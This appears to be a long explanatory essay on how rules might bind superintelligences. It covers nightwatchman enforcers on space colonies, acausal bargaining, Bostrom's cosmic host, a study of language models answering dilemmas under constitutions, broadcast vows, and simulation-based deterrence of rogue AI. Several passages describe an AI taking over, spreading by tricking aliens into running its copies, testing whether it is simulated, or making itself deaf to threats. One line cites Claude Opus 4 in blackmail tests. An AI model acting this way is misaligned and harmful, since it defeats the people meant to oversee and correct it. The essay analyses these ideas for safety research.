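Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every nightwatchman uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that they are all flawed. With ten independent designs, it is practically impossible for all to be flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6 percent. Ten designs are safer if the flaw turns nightwatchmen into local tyrants, because most colonies would be spared. But if the flaw lets a colony trigger vacuum decay, a single design is safer, because one colony could kill everybody.

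Every probe could instead carry three machines of different designs, any one of which could block a dangerous act. If their flaws were independent, all three would be flawed in only one case in a million. But a single faulty machine could also block harmless acts, and the three might fight one another for control of the colony.

### Surveillance and the guarantee

To enforce its code, the nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, forbidden launches and attempts to disable it. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site. Forethought compares this with Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that would monitor each person to prevent a catastrophe, but hopes that watching heavy industry would be enough. The level of surveillance could depend on the danger. A few people avoiding their taxes would do little harm, so tax checks could be lax, but checks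 against vacuum decay would have to be extremely strict.

The ban on astronomical suffering is harder to reconcile with privacy. A factory for fast probes may be large and hot enough to spot from outside, but suffering digital minds could run on ordinary computers. The nightwatchman would have to look inside the computations to find them, and in a digital civilisation those computations might be people's private thoughts.

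Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because technology for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks people will probably learn to build provably secure AIs with precise limits on what they may do. Forethought says it "would probably oppose" the nightwatchman without strong guarantees that it would enforce only the narrow code.

The founders would therefore face the same difficulty as anyone trying to check whether a superintelligence has bound itself. They would have some advantages, since they would design the machine, could test it for as long as they liked, and could refuse to launch it. But a proof can show only that a program follows its specification, and the supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that superintelligences might have to help work out what counts as torture or slavery. The founders might thus have to trust one superintelligence's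 moral judgement before they could specify the limits of another.

### Who would write the rules?

Forethought leaves open who would vote on the code and how. The founders would write the code before nearly everyone it would govern is born. Almost anybody might accept a rule against destroying the universe, but a rule protecting property also preserves whatever distribution of property exists when the probes leave.

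In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims to space resources that they can sell, and some end up buying other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would make today's differences in wealth permanent. Even the poor would be rich by present standards, but resources could also buy computing power and therefore a longer life. The owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control.

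It proposes banning the sale of these claims, much as many countries ban the sale of organs. This would prevent some trades that both sides wanted. The supplement itself considers a milder rule, a waiting period before selling. It also considers handing out the resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. A commenter on the essay warns that people could copy themselves to claim extra shares. The essay's defender answers that a person and all their copies could count as one claimant.

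Handing out resources in stages would better suit an enforcer that nobody can overrule, because people could correct an unfair first round in later ones. It would also reduce the temptation to grab as much as possible before the rules become permanent. The critic acknowledges that the supplement notes this danger too. If people expect their bargaining power to decide what they own forever, they may spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to make it safe.

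### Civilisations that nobody founded

The nightwatchman's advantage depends on someone putting it aboard before the colony exists. A civilisation that arises independently develops on its own planet and builds its own computers, so nobody has the chance to install one in advance. An outside authority would have to get a nightwatchman there before takeoff, and would again face all the delays caused by distance.

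Stone wants any galactic government to identify emerging alien civilisations and either integrate itself into them or collaborate with them. A growing network of nightwatchmen might reach some inhabited planets before the locals had advanced technology. It could then probably control what they later built, as the police probes described earlier could, though the locals would have had no say in its rules. A civilisation that already had its own superintelligence would have good reason to keep out a machine designed to overpower it, so the network could impose its code there only by winning a war.

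Such a civilisation could still destroy every guarded colony within reach. Suppose the nightwatchmen worked perfectly, but aliens had settled a billion independent systems, each with a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would still be 63 percent. Stone concludes that if aliens exist, "there is no long-term future", but acknowledges that civilisations facing the same danger might learn to coordinate or deter one another.

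## Would a newcomer follow the rules of civilisations it has never met?

A civilisation that arises on its own may never meet or hear from an enforcer. It could still follow other civilisations' rules if it concluded that those civilisations probably existed and worked out what they would want. The blogger Scott Alexander turned this idea into a short story, *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*.

An AI wakes up near the centre of a galaxy about 2.3 billion years ago. Its makers have told it to maximise a variable called A. Within milliseconds, it calculates that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any older one would be far stronger and would probably destroy it. But it could build terrible weapons before the older AI destroyed it, so it might be able to negotiate a surrender. It builds a model of the older AI and negotiates with the model rather than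 waiting for the older AI to arrive.

The model, Older Brother, answers that it is afraid too, because when it wakes up it can't know that it is the oldest. The two agree that whichever proves stronger will spare the weaker. They might divide up territory, or each might adopt the average of both their goals. Older Brother then demands that the younger AI also spare, and hide from, any species that might one day build a superintelligence. Older Brother will destroy any AI that hasn't committed to this. The younger AI accepts, which is why humans later see an empty sky. The story gives the keepers in the zoo hypothesis a motive.

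### Where the inference could fail

For a real newcomer to reason this way, all of the following would have to be true.

1. An older superintelligence exists and will eventually meet the newcomer. Alexander's AI infers this from the age of the universe. But if Hanson is right that humanity is early, a newcomer from Earth might meet nobody for a billion years.
2. The older AI is stronger. One reader of the story doubts this. Once an AI has improved its software as far as it can, it grows only as fast as it can take over star systems, so a good location may matter more than age.
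3. Both AIs prefer a deal to a fight.
4. The older AI went through the same reasoning when it was young, and committed itself then.
5. It still keeps the commitment after finding out that it is the stronger one. A causal decision theorist that had not bound itself would have no reason to.
6. The newcomer can guess the terms. If it promises to divide territory by distance and the older AI expects a division by age, they may fight anyway.

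It isn't obvious that an AI would prefer a deal to a fight. Older Brother describes two civilisations 1,000 light-years apart, each about to build a superintelligence and each seeing the other as it was 1,000 years ago. When one of them succeeds, its AI can't tell whether it is first. Suppose each star system is worth 1 and the stronger AI would take both. At even odds, fighting is worth 1 on average, the same as keeping one system for certain. Another reader points out that an AI that values every star equally would therefore prefer a 50.001 percent chance of everything to a certain half.

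The deal looks better if war is destructive or the two goals are compatible. If war would destroy a tenth of everything, such an AI would prefer it only if its chance of winning were above about 56 percent. If adopting the average goal gave each AI 70 percent of what it could achieve by ruling alone, the deal would be worth 1.4 to each.

How much the weaker side can demand depends on its weapons. A reader suggests that if each side could wreck nearly all of the other's star systems, they might split everything evenly, however unequal they were. If the weaker side could destroy only its own systems, it would get much less, and if it couldn't do even that in time, it would have nothing to bargain with. A newcomer that met a strong neighbour early in its own takeoff would probably be in that last position.

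Older Brother's demand to spare young species depends even more on decision theory. A reader objects that by the time an AI considers the demand, it already exists, and nothing it does can undo its creation. If a species dies before building an AI, that AI can never retaliate. On this reasoning, an AI should make peace with any equals it meets and wipe out every species that might build a competitor. Older Brother instead reasons like an updateless agent, as if it didn't yet know whether it would ever exist.

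### Cooperation through similarity

Alexander's AIs reach an acausal agreement by modelling each other in detail. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs only the belief that some distant agents think alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can send in "C", which gives each of the other players 2 dollars, or "D", which gives the sender 5 dollars. They can't communicate, but they have read in the letter that they all think in similar ways about problems like this one.

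Suppose each of 20 players sends either "C", which gives every other player 2 dollars, or "D", which gives the sender 5 dollars. Each player earns 5 dollars more by sending "D", whatever the others do. But if everyone sends "D", each gets 5 dollars, and if everyone sends "C", each gets 38. Hofstadter argued that players who know they think alike should expect to choose alike, and so should cooperate, which he called superrationality. The players needn't be identical. If you think that sending "C" raises the probability that each of the other 19 does so by x, you can expect to gain 38x dollars and lose 5, so sending "C" is worthwhile if x is above about 13 percentage points.

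Oesterheld applies this to agents that can never interact. Suppose one AI cares only about reducing suffering and has almost eliminated it in its own region. It can use some resources to reduce suffering slightly more, which it values at 1, or to build a flourishing society full of art and science, which others value at 100. Another AI, far beyond its reach, cares only about art. Its region is full of art, but also of suffering that it could easily relieve. Each gains 1 if both serve only their own goals, but 100 if both help the other's cause. Neither will ever find out what the other did. Even so, the suffering reducer should help if deciding to do so raises its estimate of the chance that the art lover will help too by more than 1 percentage point.

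A causal decision theorist would not help. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that cooperating with such an agent would be foolish, since it wouldn't cooperate in return. Two evidential decision theorists could cooperate if each thought the other would probably make the same decision.

Most distant agents are probably not very similar to the newcomer. Oesterheld replies that weak correlations are enough if the universe is large. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, that means 10 million more cooperators. But large numbers increase the losses as well as the gains. Suppose there are a billion suffering reducers and a billion art lovers. Each art lover who helps reduces suffering by 100 units, and each reducer who works on art instead gives up 1 unit. If one reducer's decision to help makes each art lover 1 percentage point more likely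 to help, suffering falls by 1 billion units. If it also makes each fellow reducer 50 percentage points more likely to work on art, 500 million units of that gain are lost. Helping is still worthwhile here, but it wouldn't be if the correlation with fellow reducers were more than 100 times as strong as the correlation with art lovers.

Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what the newcomer does, which would make cooperation backfire. Oesterheld thinks there are few of these, because evolution would have little reason to produce them. Agents also can't all do the opposite of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

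It is harder to decide what cooperation consists of. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players who can't talk to each other may send each other cake.

| | Enjoyment of a vanilla cake | Enjoyment of a strawberry cake | Starts with | Enjoyment at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 3 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

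Many exchanges would make all three better off. One gives them 6, 4 and 2, which Player 1 prefers, and another gives them 4, 8 and 2, which Player 2 prefers. If the players act on different plans, some may end up worse off than they started. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' goals, with weights that give each cooperator the same gain. A newcomer would need to know roughly what those goals were, and to agree with strangers about how to compare their gains.

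The method also works only for agents that care about places they will never see. A newcomer that wanted only its own galaxy to go well would gain nothing from favours done far away. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists as its first premise a large or infinite universe with vast numbers of civilisations. CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists work from 2017 to 2025, but CLR says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

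### Would the rules be familiar?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in the essay *Acausal normalcy* that if many civilisations reason about each other in this way, they might arrive at general rules instead of separate bargains. He thinks Alexander's method of bargaining with a simulation is wasteful. If civilisation A simulates B while B is simulating A, then A must also simulate B's simulation of A, and so on. Written arguments avoid this regress, much as two FairBots avoid it by proving that both will cooperate.

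Bargaining with one civilisation at a time would also be inefficient. A civilisation would do better to work out what many others value and provide that, because they would all reward it at once. The civilisation could also help decide what everyone tolerates, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.

Critch expects the most widely accepted rules to be about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which means asking for consent before crossing them. Under such a rule, aliens should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth. He suggests that moral philosophers have long done a rough version of this reasoning, since they ask what reflective beings in general should agree to.

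The AI researcher Wei Dai asks why civilisations wouldn't instead combine all their goals into one. Critch answers that combining goals also requires rules about boundaries. The parties must decide whether to add or multiply their goals, for instance, and guard against any party that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. Dai also suggests that most of the parties might be AIs that escaped their makers' control, which would make their rules even harder to predict. Another commenter expects aggressive expanders to have the most influence because they will own the most.

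A rule about consent also doesn't settle the difficult cases. A civilisation that launches probes towards uninhabited stars crosses nobody's border, but its neighbours may feel threatened. An outside authority that secretly put a nightwatchman on an inhabited planet would plainly break the rule, even if it did so to prevent a disaster. Critch himself doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms, and says they don't solve the problem of making AI safe.

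### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom gives the absent civilisations more authority. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, for several independent reasons. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply many universes. We may be living in a simulation, or a religion may be right about God. Humans may also build superintelligences that become part of the host.

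The host's members might come to share norms by growing more alike. Sufficiently wise minds, or technologically advanced societies with AI advisers, may converge on the same values. Bostrom also considers the possibility that nearly all AIs that go wrong do so in the same direction. Members with different values might instead coordinate, through contact or by modelling each other's choices. Even members at war might favour a common norm, just as two fighting countries might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

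A newcomer would have prudential reasons to follow these norms if its treatment depended on its conduct. Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason. First, morality may partly consist of cosmic norms. Second, a newcomer may owe the host deference, as a traveller on a sleeper train should leave the window open if everyone else in the compartment wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Third, the host may know more than the newcomer about right and wrong, as it does about nearly everything else.

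He concludes that humans should try to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and cooperates widely. It might be free to use part of its resources as it liked, and it might have some say in what the norms are. But it shouldn't insist on its own idea of a fair vote, because the host might give one vote to each civilisation, or to each unit of energy, or more votes to the oldest members.

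If the host can't reach Earth, a superintelligence built here could be its best means of influencing this region. The superintelligence would understand the host's norms better than humans do and have the power to put them into practice. Bostrom therefore thinks the host may want humans to build one, and may dislike delays that make it much less likely that they ever will. If a leading developer paused for six months to check its safety measures, this would add little to the risk that humans never build one, because competitors would eventually catch up. A worldwide six-month ban would add more, because governments might keep extending the ban.

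The host might still want humans to learn to control AI first. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies, so an AI with human values might be easy to satisfy and a good neighbour. An AI that had escaped its makers' control might want everything. But if the host consists mostly of such AIs and they all share the same goal, it might prefer another one like them.

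As that example shows, we can conclude little from the argument without knowing something about the host. A host that fears competitors might want no new superintelligence at all. Uncertainty about what the host wants also affects whether the newcomer should obey. In the earlier example, a rule worth 5 to break was worth obeying if the newcomer thought an enforcer was more than about 7 percent likely. Suppose it is 50 percent sure that a host exists and will act, but can think of 20 equally likely rules that can't all be obeyed at once. Each rule then has only a 2.5 percent chance of being the one enforced, which is below 7 percent, so none is worth obeying.

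The newcomer's motives for complying may also weaken as it learns more. Bostrom acknowledges that some of the prudential reasons depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a later, better-informed civilisation may no longer have. An AI that has searched its galaxy and found nobody may decide it has little to fear and stop complying, unless it bound itself beforehand or has moral reasons to continue.

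### An AI that defers to strangers

Humans could also build an AI to defer to other superintelligences that might exist elsewhere, in the hope that some of them care about people like us. Bostrom (2014) suggested this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* as a fallback in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI human values.

His first version would have the AI copy whatever it believes alien superintelligences build. Programmers would have to define what counts as a good copy. By a crude physical measure, a large human might be more similar to a cylinder of the same size than to a small human. In a second version, the AI would imagine a message appearing in front of an alien superintelligence, asking what program it would like the AI to run. The AI would then run the program it thinks the alien would choose. If aliens knew that AIs like this existed, they might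 make many copies of themselves to get more votes on the program, so the AI would need a way to count only those that arose independently.

The third version relies on acausal trade. Humans would give the AI a second goal that it can't achieve alone but others can easily help with. For example, it might want alien AIs to build a "cookie", a particular data file of about a megabyte. In return for building cookies, the aliens would get some influence over what the AI does here. They could use that influence to have the AI look after the people on Earth, even though they know nothing about them.

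Bostrom gives a formula for combining the two goals. If U₁ is the AI's success at its main goal and U₂ the share of alien AIs that build a cookie, the AI maximises roughly

U₁(1 + γU₂),

where γ is the weight given to cookies. Suppose the main goal has gone wrong, and the AI wants only to turn 100 billion galaxies into paperclips. With γ at 0.1, getting 1 percent of alien AIs to build cookies multiplies its success by 1.001. It would therefore give up to 0.1 percent of its galaxies, or 100 million, for this. If the aliens captured 1 percent of that, 1 percent of them cared about humans at all, and those gave humans 1 percent of their influence, 100 galaxies would go to humanity. (Bostrom's own figures are ten times as large, which doesn't fit his formula.)

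The file has to be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilisation like ours to make by accident. A superintelligence could try a septillion different files, so a rough guess would do. The AI must also believe that there are aliens who reason acausally and have thought of making this trade. Bostrom admits that a paperclip maximiser might not care about anything that happened beyond its reach, so the second goal has to be part of its design.

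### Taking the argument apart

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, the critique mentioned at the start, identifies five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. Alien civilisations must be rational in some recognisable way. Some must be able to coordinate over great distances and have stable preferences about what happens across the universe. Some of those preferences must give outsiders a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent.

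The critique draws on biology to question whether aliens would be rational in the required sense. Octopuses have dextrous limbs and solve problems well, but have never needed advanced technology such as radio telescopes. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that human-like thought is a recent accident of evolution that we shouldn't expect to find elsewhere. Aliens might be well adapted to their worlds without having anything like our ideas of fairness or agreement.

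Distance makes coordination difficult. Civilisations might meet only at the edges of their territory, and could then make rules only about what they could check from there. Those that never met would have to rely on their similarity to each other, which may be too weak a basis for coordination.

Many advanced civilisations might not care what happens elsewhere. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined civilisations that merge into their surroundings and stop expanding. Others might sleep for billions of years to save their energy until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. The futurist John Smart suggests that advanced civilisations would avoid sending messages because doing so would make younger civilisations less diverse. If the host is only a small part of all advanced life, others have less reason to follow its preferences.

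The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm survives because many parties expect each other to follow it. If a single power can impose its will at almost no loss to itself, that is domination. A newcomer might be wise to obey such a power but would have weaker moral reasons to do so than to follow a norm. Even a superintelligence may be unable to tell by thought alone whether a host exists, so it may need to find actual aliens to discover the rules.

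Some rules might survive these doubts because they would suit almost any cooperative civilisation. The critique proposes that such civilisations keep accurate beliefs, give some moral weight to every being that can be harmed, prioritise preventing extreme suffering, cooperate in proportion to how similar they are, and avoid irreversible acts. But this list assumes the civilisations are already reflective and cooperative, so it offers little guidance on restraining one that isn't.

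### How language models respond to the idea

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, an early 2026 paper by the critique's author, tested whether language models would side with a cosmic host if their instructions told them to take it seriously. The experiment began with a 37-clause constitution, a set of principles for an AI's behaviour, based on an early one by Anthropic. Six AI delegates proposed amendments from different ethical standpoints. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, one was a Kantian, another represented Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and a third spoke for the host. A language model merged the amendments into two constitutions, one with the chance of a host set at 10 percent and the other at 90 percent.

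The author then added these constitutions to other models' prompts. Each model faced 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, and had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's preferences. The author usually ran the set three times.

With no constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host in 18 percent of cases, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus chose it in 3 to 7 percent. Gemini's share rose by 17 percentage points under the 90 percent constitution and fell by 15 under the 10 percent one. Claude Opus 4.6's share hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare much less often under the 90 percent constitution, but mostly switched to reducing suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the host less often than it had with no constitution.

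A further test removed every mention of aliens, simulations and human welfare from the constitution, leaving only advice to choose policies that would work well if similar agents everywhere followed them. Gemini 3 Pro's share of host answers rose by 25 points over its baseline, more than when the constitution described the host. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose by 26 points, compared with 12 under the 90 percent constitution. The author takes this as a sign that the Gemini models were responding to the decision theory and not just to mentions of aliens and simulations. But the shorter constitution also lacked a clause that put preventing severe suffering above everything else, and its absence may have let the models choose the host more often.

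That clause had a visible effect in a dilemma called the Empathy Engine, where the host's project made trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models sided with the host when they had no constitution, but chose to stop the suffering under the constitution that gave the most weight to the host. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that reasons before answering argued that tolerating such suffering as a policy would make cosmic cooperation impossible.

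The models also answered an existing set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Under the 90 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 and GPT-5.1 moved 6. So Opus accepted some of the reasoning that would let a host influence it, but still mostly declined to side with the host.

In longer conversations, the models criticised the idea better than they defended it. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1 had instructions to be a little more sympathetic to the host than its partner was, but gave in after about two dozen turns. When three models talked under the 10 percent constitution, Gemini insisted the document expressed 90 percent confidence, although the others quoted the actual figure.

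Three runs of 30 dilemmas give only 90 answers per model, so a change of 3 points is about three answers. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, and they may have been imitating science fiction. Prompts may also affect a model much less than training does. In the tests, models from different companies responded very differently to the same argument, which is a problem for a host that hopes every newcomer will work out the same rules.

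### Broadcasting a vow

Some people have proposed that humanity announce rules of its own instead of waiting for a host. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet* proposes sending other civilisations everything we know about how to align AI, which means making its goals match its makers' values. The message would also include a vow about how an aligned superintelligence built by humans would act if it later met another.

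- If the other AI is not aligned with its makers, ours will attack it, or fill space with whatever it most dislikes.
- If the other AI is aligned, but its makers heard the vow and didn't make the same one, ours will still treat it as an enemy, though perhaps less harshly.
- If its makers did make the same vow, and ours can confirm this from its source code, the two will share the universe.

The vow's main purpose is to protect humans from their own mistakes. If they build a misaligned AI, the AI might fear meeting aliens who have made the same vow, and so change its goals to leave something for the humans who built it.

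The proposal assumes that each AI expands in a sphere at close to the speed of light, so its resources grow as the cube of its age, and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. If the AI from Earth had been expanding for 2 million years and the alien one for 1 million, ours would have eight times the resources and an eight in nine chance of winning.

Under these assumptions, fighting gives our AI an eight in nine chance of getting all 9 units, which is worth 8 on average, the same as it already has. An AI that valued every unit equally would therefore concede nothing to avoid war unless the war was destructive. If war would ruin a quarter of everything, the AI would concede up to a quarter of its resources to avoid it. Humans could live very well on far less than that, so they might benefit even if the AI feared war only slightly.

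A more basic difficulty is sending the vow. The author concedes that Earth's radio signals would be legible for only a few hundred light-years, and that nobody knows how to explain AI alignment to aliens from scratch. Sending the message might take an aligned superintelligence, and humans who had one would no longer need the vow's protection. The author hopes that making the vow without sending it would at least be evidence that aliens had done the same.

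The vow is also a threat, which an updateless AI might ignore. Unlike destroying a dangerous neighbour, filling space with things that neighbour hates could not count as self-defence. The author accepts that the vow is coercive but replies that aliens who take the free advice without joining the vow are themselves failing to cooperate.

Listeners could respond by attacking first. A reader of Alexander's story made this point about Older Brother, whose vow is similar, arguing that no sane AI would let another keep growing once it knew the other had committed to doing as much harm as possible to anyone who hadn't made certain promises. The vow would give even peaceful civilisations that didn't want to join a reason to fear us.

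The vow would also come from a weak sender. Humans have no weapons that can reach another star, and no aligned superintelligence to carry out the vow. Another reader of the story notes that an AI that has been conquering young civilisations may well be stronger than the one that vowed to punish it. Humans today also can't show that an AI they haven't built yet will fight a war for them millions of years from now. A distant listener might learn from the vow only that its sender is hostile and not yet dangerous.

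### Broadcasting a warning

A milder proposal is to warn aliens that Earth may soon create a dangerous superintelligence, and that they should not run any program or build any machine described in later signals from Earth. An AI might spread faster by tricking aliens into running a copy of it than by sending ships. If the warning prevented this, the AI would have less to gain from seizing control of Earth, and might be less willing to risk trying.

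The warning would also ask aliens to treat an AI from Earth better if it had treated its makers well, and promise that humans would treat AIs made by aliens the same way. Existing transmitters, such as those that communicate with space probes, could send it. The proposal suggests aiming some of the signals at the Andromeda galaxy, because the AI would then have to wait about 5 million years before it could conclude that nobody there would answer.

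Critics object that the signal would be far too weak to detect at that distance, and that nearby aliens would probably know about Earth already. A supporter replies that the signal is really meant for the AI on Earth. If a man called Jack is about to kill you, shouting his name out of an open window might deter him, because neither of you knows whether there are police outside.

If humans later built a safe AI, aliens who had received the warning might distrust everything that AI sent them. Even if nobody hears the broadcast, campaigning for it could make other work on AI safety look foolish. The danger of attracting hostile aliens seems smaller, since Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. Gemini 3 Pro took that danger more seriously in one of the conversations about the host, and objected that trying to look cooperative bets humanity's future on the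 universe being "a polite society".

Unlike the vow, the warning requires very little of the AI. Suppose keeping humans alive and prosperous would take a billionth of everything the AI could have, and the aliens' rewards and punishments are as large as in the earlier example. The AI should then comply if it thinks there is at least a one in 700 million chance that aliens will judge it by how it treated its makers, as long as it doesn't think others are just as likely to punish it for being kind. But an AI that reasoned like the one in Alexander's story would think of such aliens within milliseconds of waking up, so a broadcast would matter only if it made them seem more likely to exist or to care how the AI treated its makers.

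## Could simulations enforce the rules?

An authority that can't reach a newcomer might still control everything the newcomer sees if it built the world the newcomer lives in. *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors want to, or people with experiences like ours almost certainly live in a simulation. Bostrom's estimate of such civilisations' computing power assumes only mechanisms that scientists already understand.

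Most people who hear this argument go on living as before. A newly powerful AI might take it more seriously, and several people have tried to find ways to use its doubt to enforce rules on it.

### Nelson's promise

In 2007 the blogger Rolf Nelson suggested a way to deter a dangerous AI that nobody had power over. Suppose somebody in 2040 builds either a friendly superintelligence or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. The rogue would turn the Earth into computers and kill everyone as a side effect.

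Nelson plans to make a public promise now. If the friendly AI comes first, in about 2050 he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue that might have existed, with the same goals and the same observations. He will run the copy until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it decides to do so, he will shut it down before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, he will let it finish. A real rogue in 2040 would have read this promise on the internet and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

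Nelson worked out the odds in a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). If taking over the world is worth 1 to the rogue, and taking over while leaving people a decent life is worth 0.999, then sparing them brings 0.999 whether or not the rogue is simulated. Killing them brings 1 in the real world and 0 in the simulation. The rogue should therefore spare them if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is simulated.

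He applied this to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Alice can build a friendly AI, while Bob would build AIXI by mistake, and they toss a coin to decide who goes first. Alice has promised that her AI will build an AIXI too, and show it whatever Bob's would have seen. AIXI then has two explanations of nearly equal length for what it sees. Either it is the first powerful AI in the world, or it is the second and Alice's AI is simulating what it sees. The simulation explanation could be almost ten bits longer and still carry enough weight, because ten extra bits divide a program's weight by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

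Nelson also made an "Open Promise", in case a superintelligence could think of a better promise. After the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it which promise would have worked best in 2007 and act as if he had made that one. That promise must take no more than a hundred-thousandth of humanity's resources and require nothing blatantly unethical.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already described a similar case with a human target. Dr Evil, safe in his base on the Moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that philosophers have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil should surrender. Nelson suspects that Elga himself would not have surrendered, and admits that hardly any human would change course because of such an argument. He asks only whether an AI might.

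Nelson lists several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the idea, or its programmers might have been sure that their own world was real and built that belief into it. It might also have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He thinks the plan has a small chance of working but is worth trying given what is at stake.

One early critic pointed out that the AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. When the friendly AI simulated it, the copy would do the same and ignore the promise. If Nelson's friends would run the copy regardless, this is a mistake, because the AI loses everything in the simulation to gain 0.001 in reality. But if they would check first and not run a copy that was sure to refuse, the AI does better by making itself unable to understand the threats.

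Nelson's version also works only on an AI whose goal can be met inside a computer. An AI that wants to finish a calculation can do that in a simulation. But a paperclip maximiser might not count simulated paperclips, and then nothing the simulators did inside the simulation would matter to it.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* named the general method "anthropic capture." The AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

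### Ten planets for one

In 2024 David Matolcsi proposed a more detailed version, which solves the paperclip problem by rewarding the AI in the real world. In his scenario, humans or a similar species build a superintelligence that shares their values, then settle a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of it to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could use real planets where life had evolved, and hide the outside universe behind an artificial sky.

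In some of these worlds an AI takes over. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the people alone. It must then change its own code so that it can never harm them and will let them live freely on their planet for at least a billion years. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves, check that the change is sound, and give the AI ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms the people instead, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

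Matolcsi requires the AI to bind itself while it still can't tell whether it is simulated, because an AI that first made itself far more intelligent might find out. It could then behave well only if it was simulated, and the people of the real Earth would get nothing. Any serious attempt to find out counts as a refusal, so the AI may not first build a much cleverer successor or start settling space on a scale that the simulators would struggle to imitate. Once it has bound itself, it can do both. It will probably become more and more confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer harm anyone on Earth.

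Suppose the AI values every planet equally and thinks it is simulated with probability p. Sparing Earth brings 10 planets if it is simulated and loses it 1 planet if it isn't. It should spare Earth if

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the simulators paid 100 planets, p would only have to be above 1 percent. This is easier to satisfy than the condition in the earlier example of an enforcer, because there the newcomer bore the cost of obeying in every case. Here it gives up a planet only if the world is real.

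Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks an AI would recognise the real world once it was out of the simulation. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and the AI could test for this with problems hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring enormous numbers. Faking a stock market's response to superintelligent trades might also be very hard without simulating a great many human brains.

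Matolcsi agrees that humans couldn't fool a superintelligence with today's technology, but thinks a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could probably fool a young AI, especially if it could alter what the AI's sensors reported. *Message to Any Future AI* adds that there may be simulations within simulations, and that an AI couldn't know how many levels there were. On that view, even an AI that broke out of one simulation couldn't be sure it had reached the real world.

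An AI can act on a suspicion without being certain, though. If a young superintelligence judged that its situation was real, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes did in the blackmail tests, it might put p well below 9 percent without running any experiment that the simulators could forbid.

### The price of a year's delay

An AI that leaves humans alive probably gives up more than one planet. The fastest way to reach the stars might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. An AI that spared the Earth might have to start more slowly, for example by building its industry on Mars.

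Matolcsi uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculates that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. If each galaxy has 100 billion planets, that is 300 billion planets a year, so an offer of ten planets is far too small. But three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that humanity could offer one part in 10 million, or about 1,500 galaxies. An AI would then accept a one-year delay if p was above about 0.2 percent.

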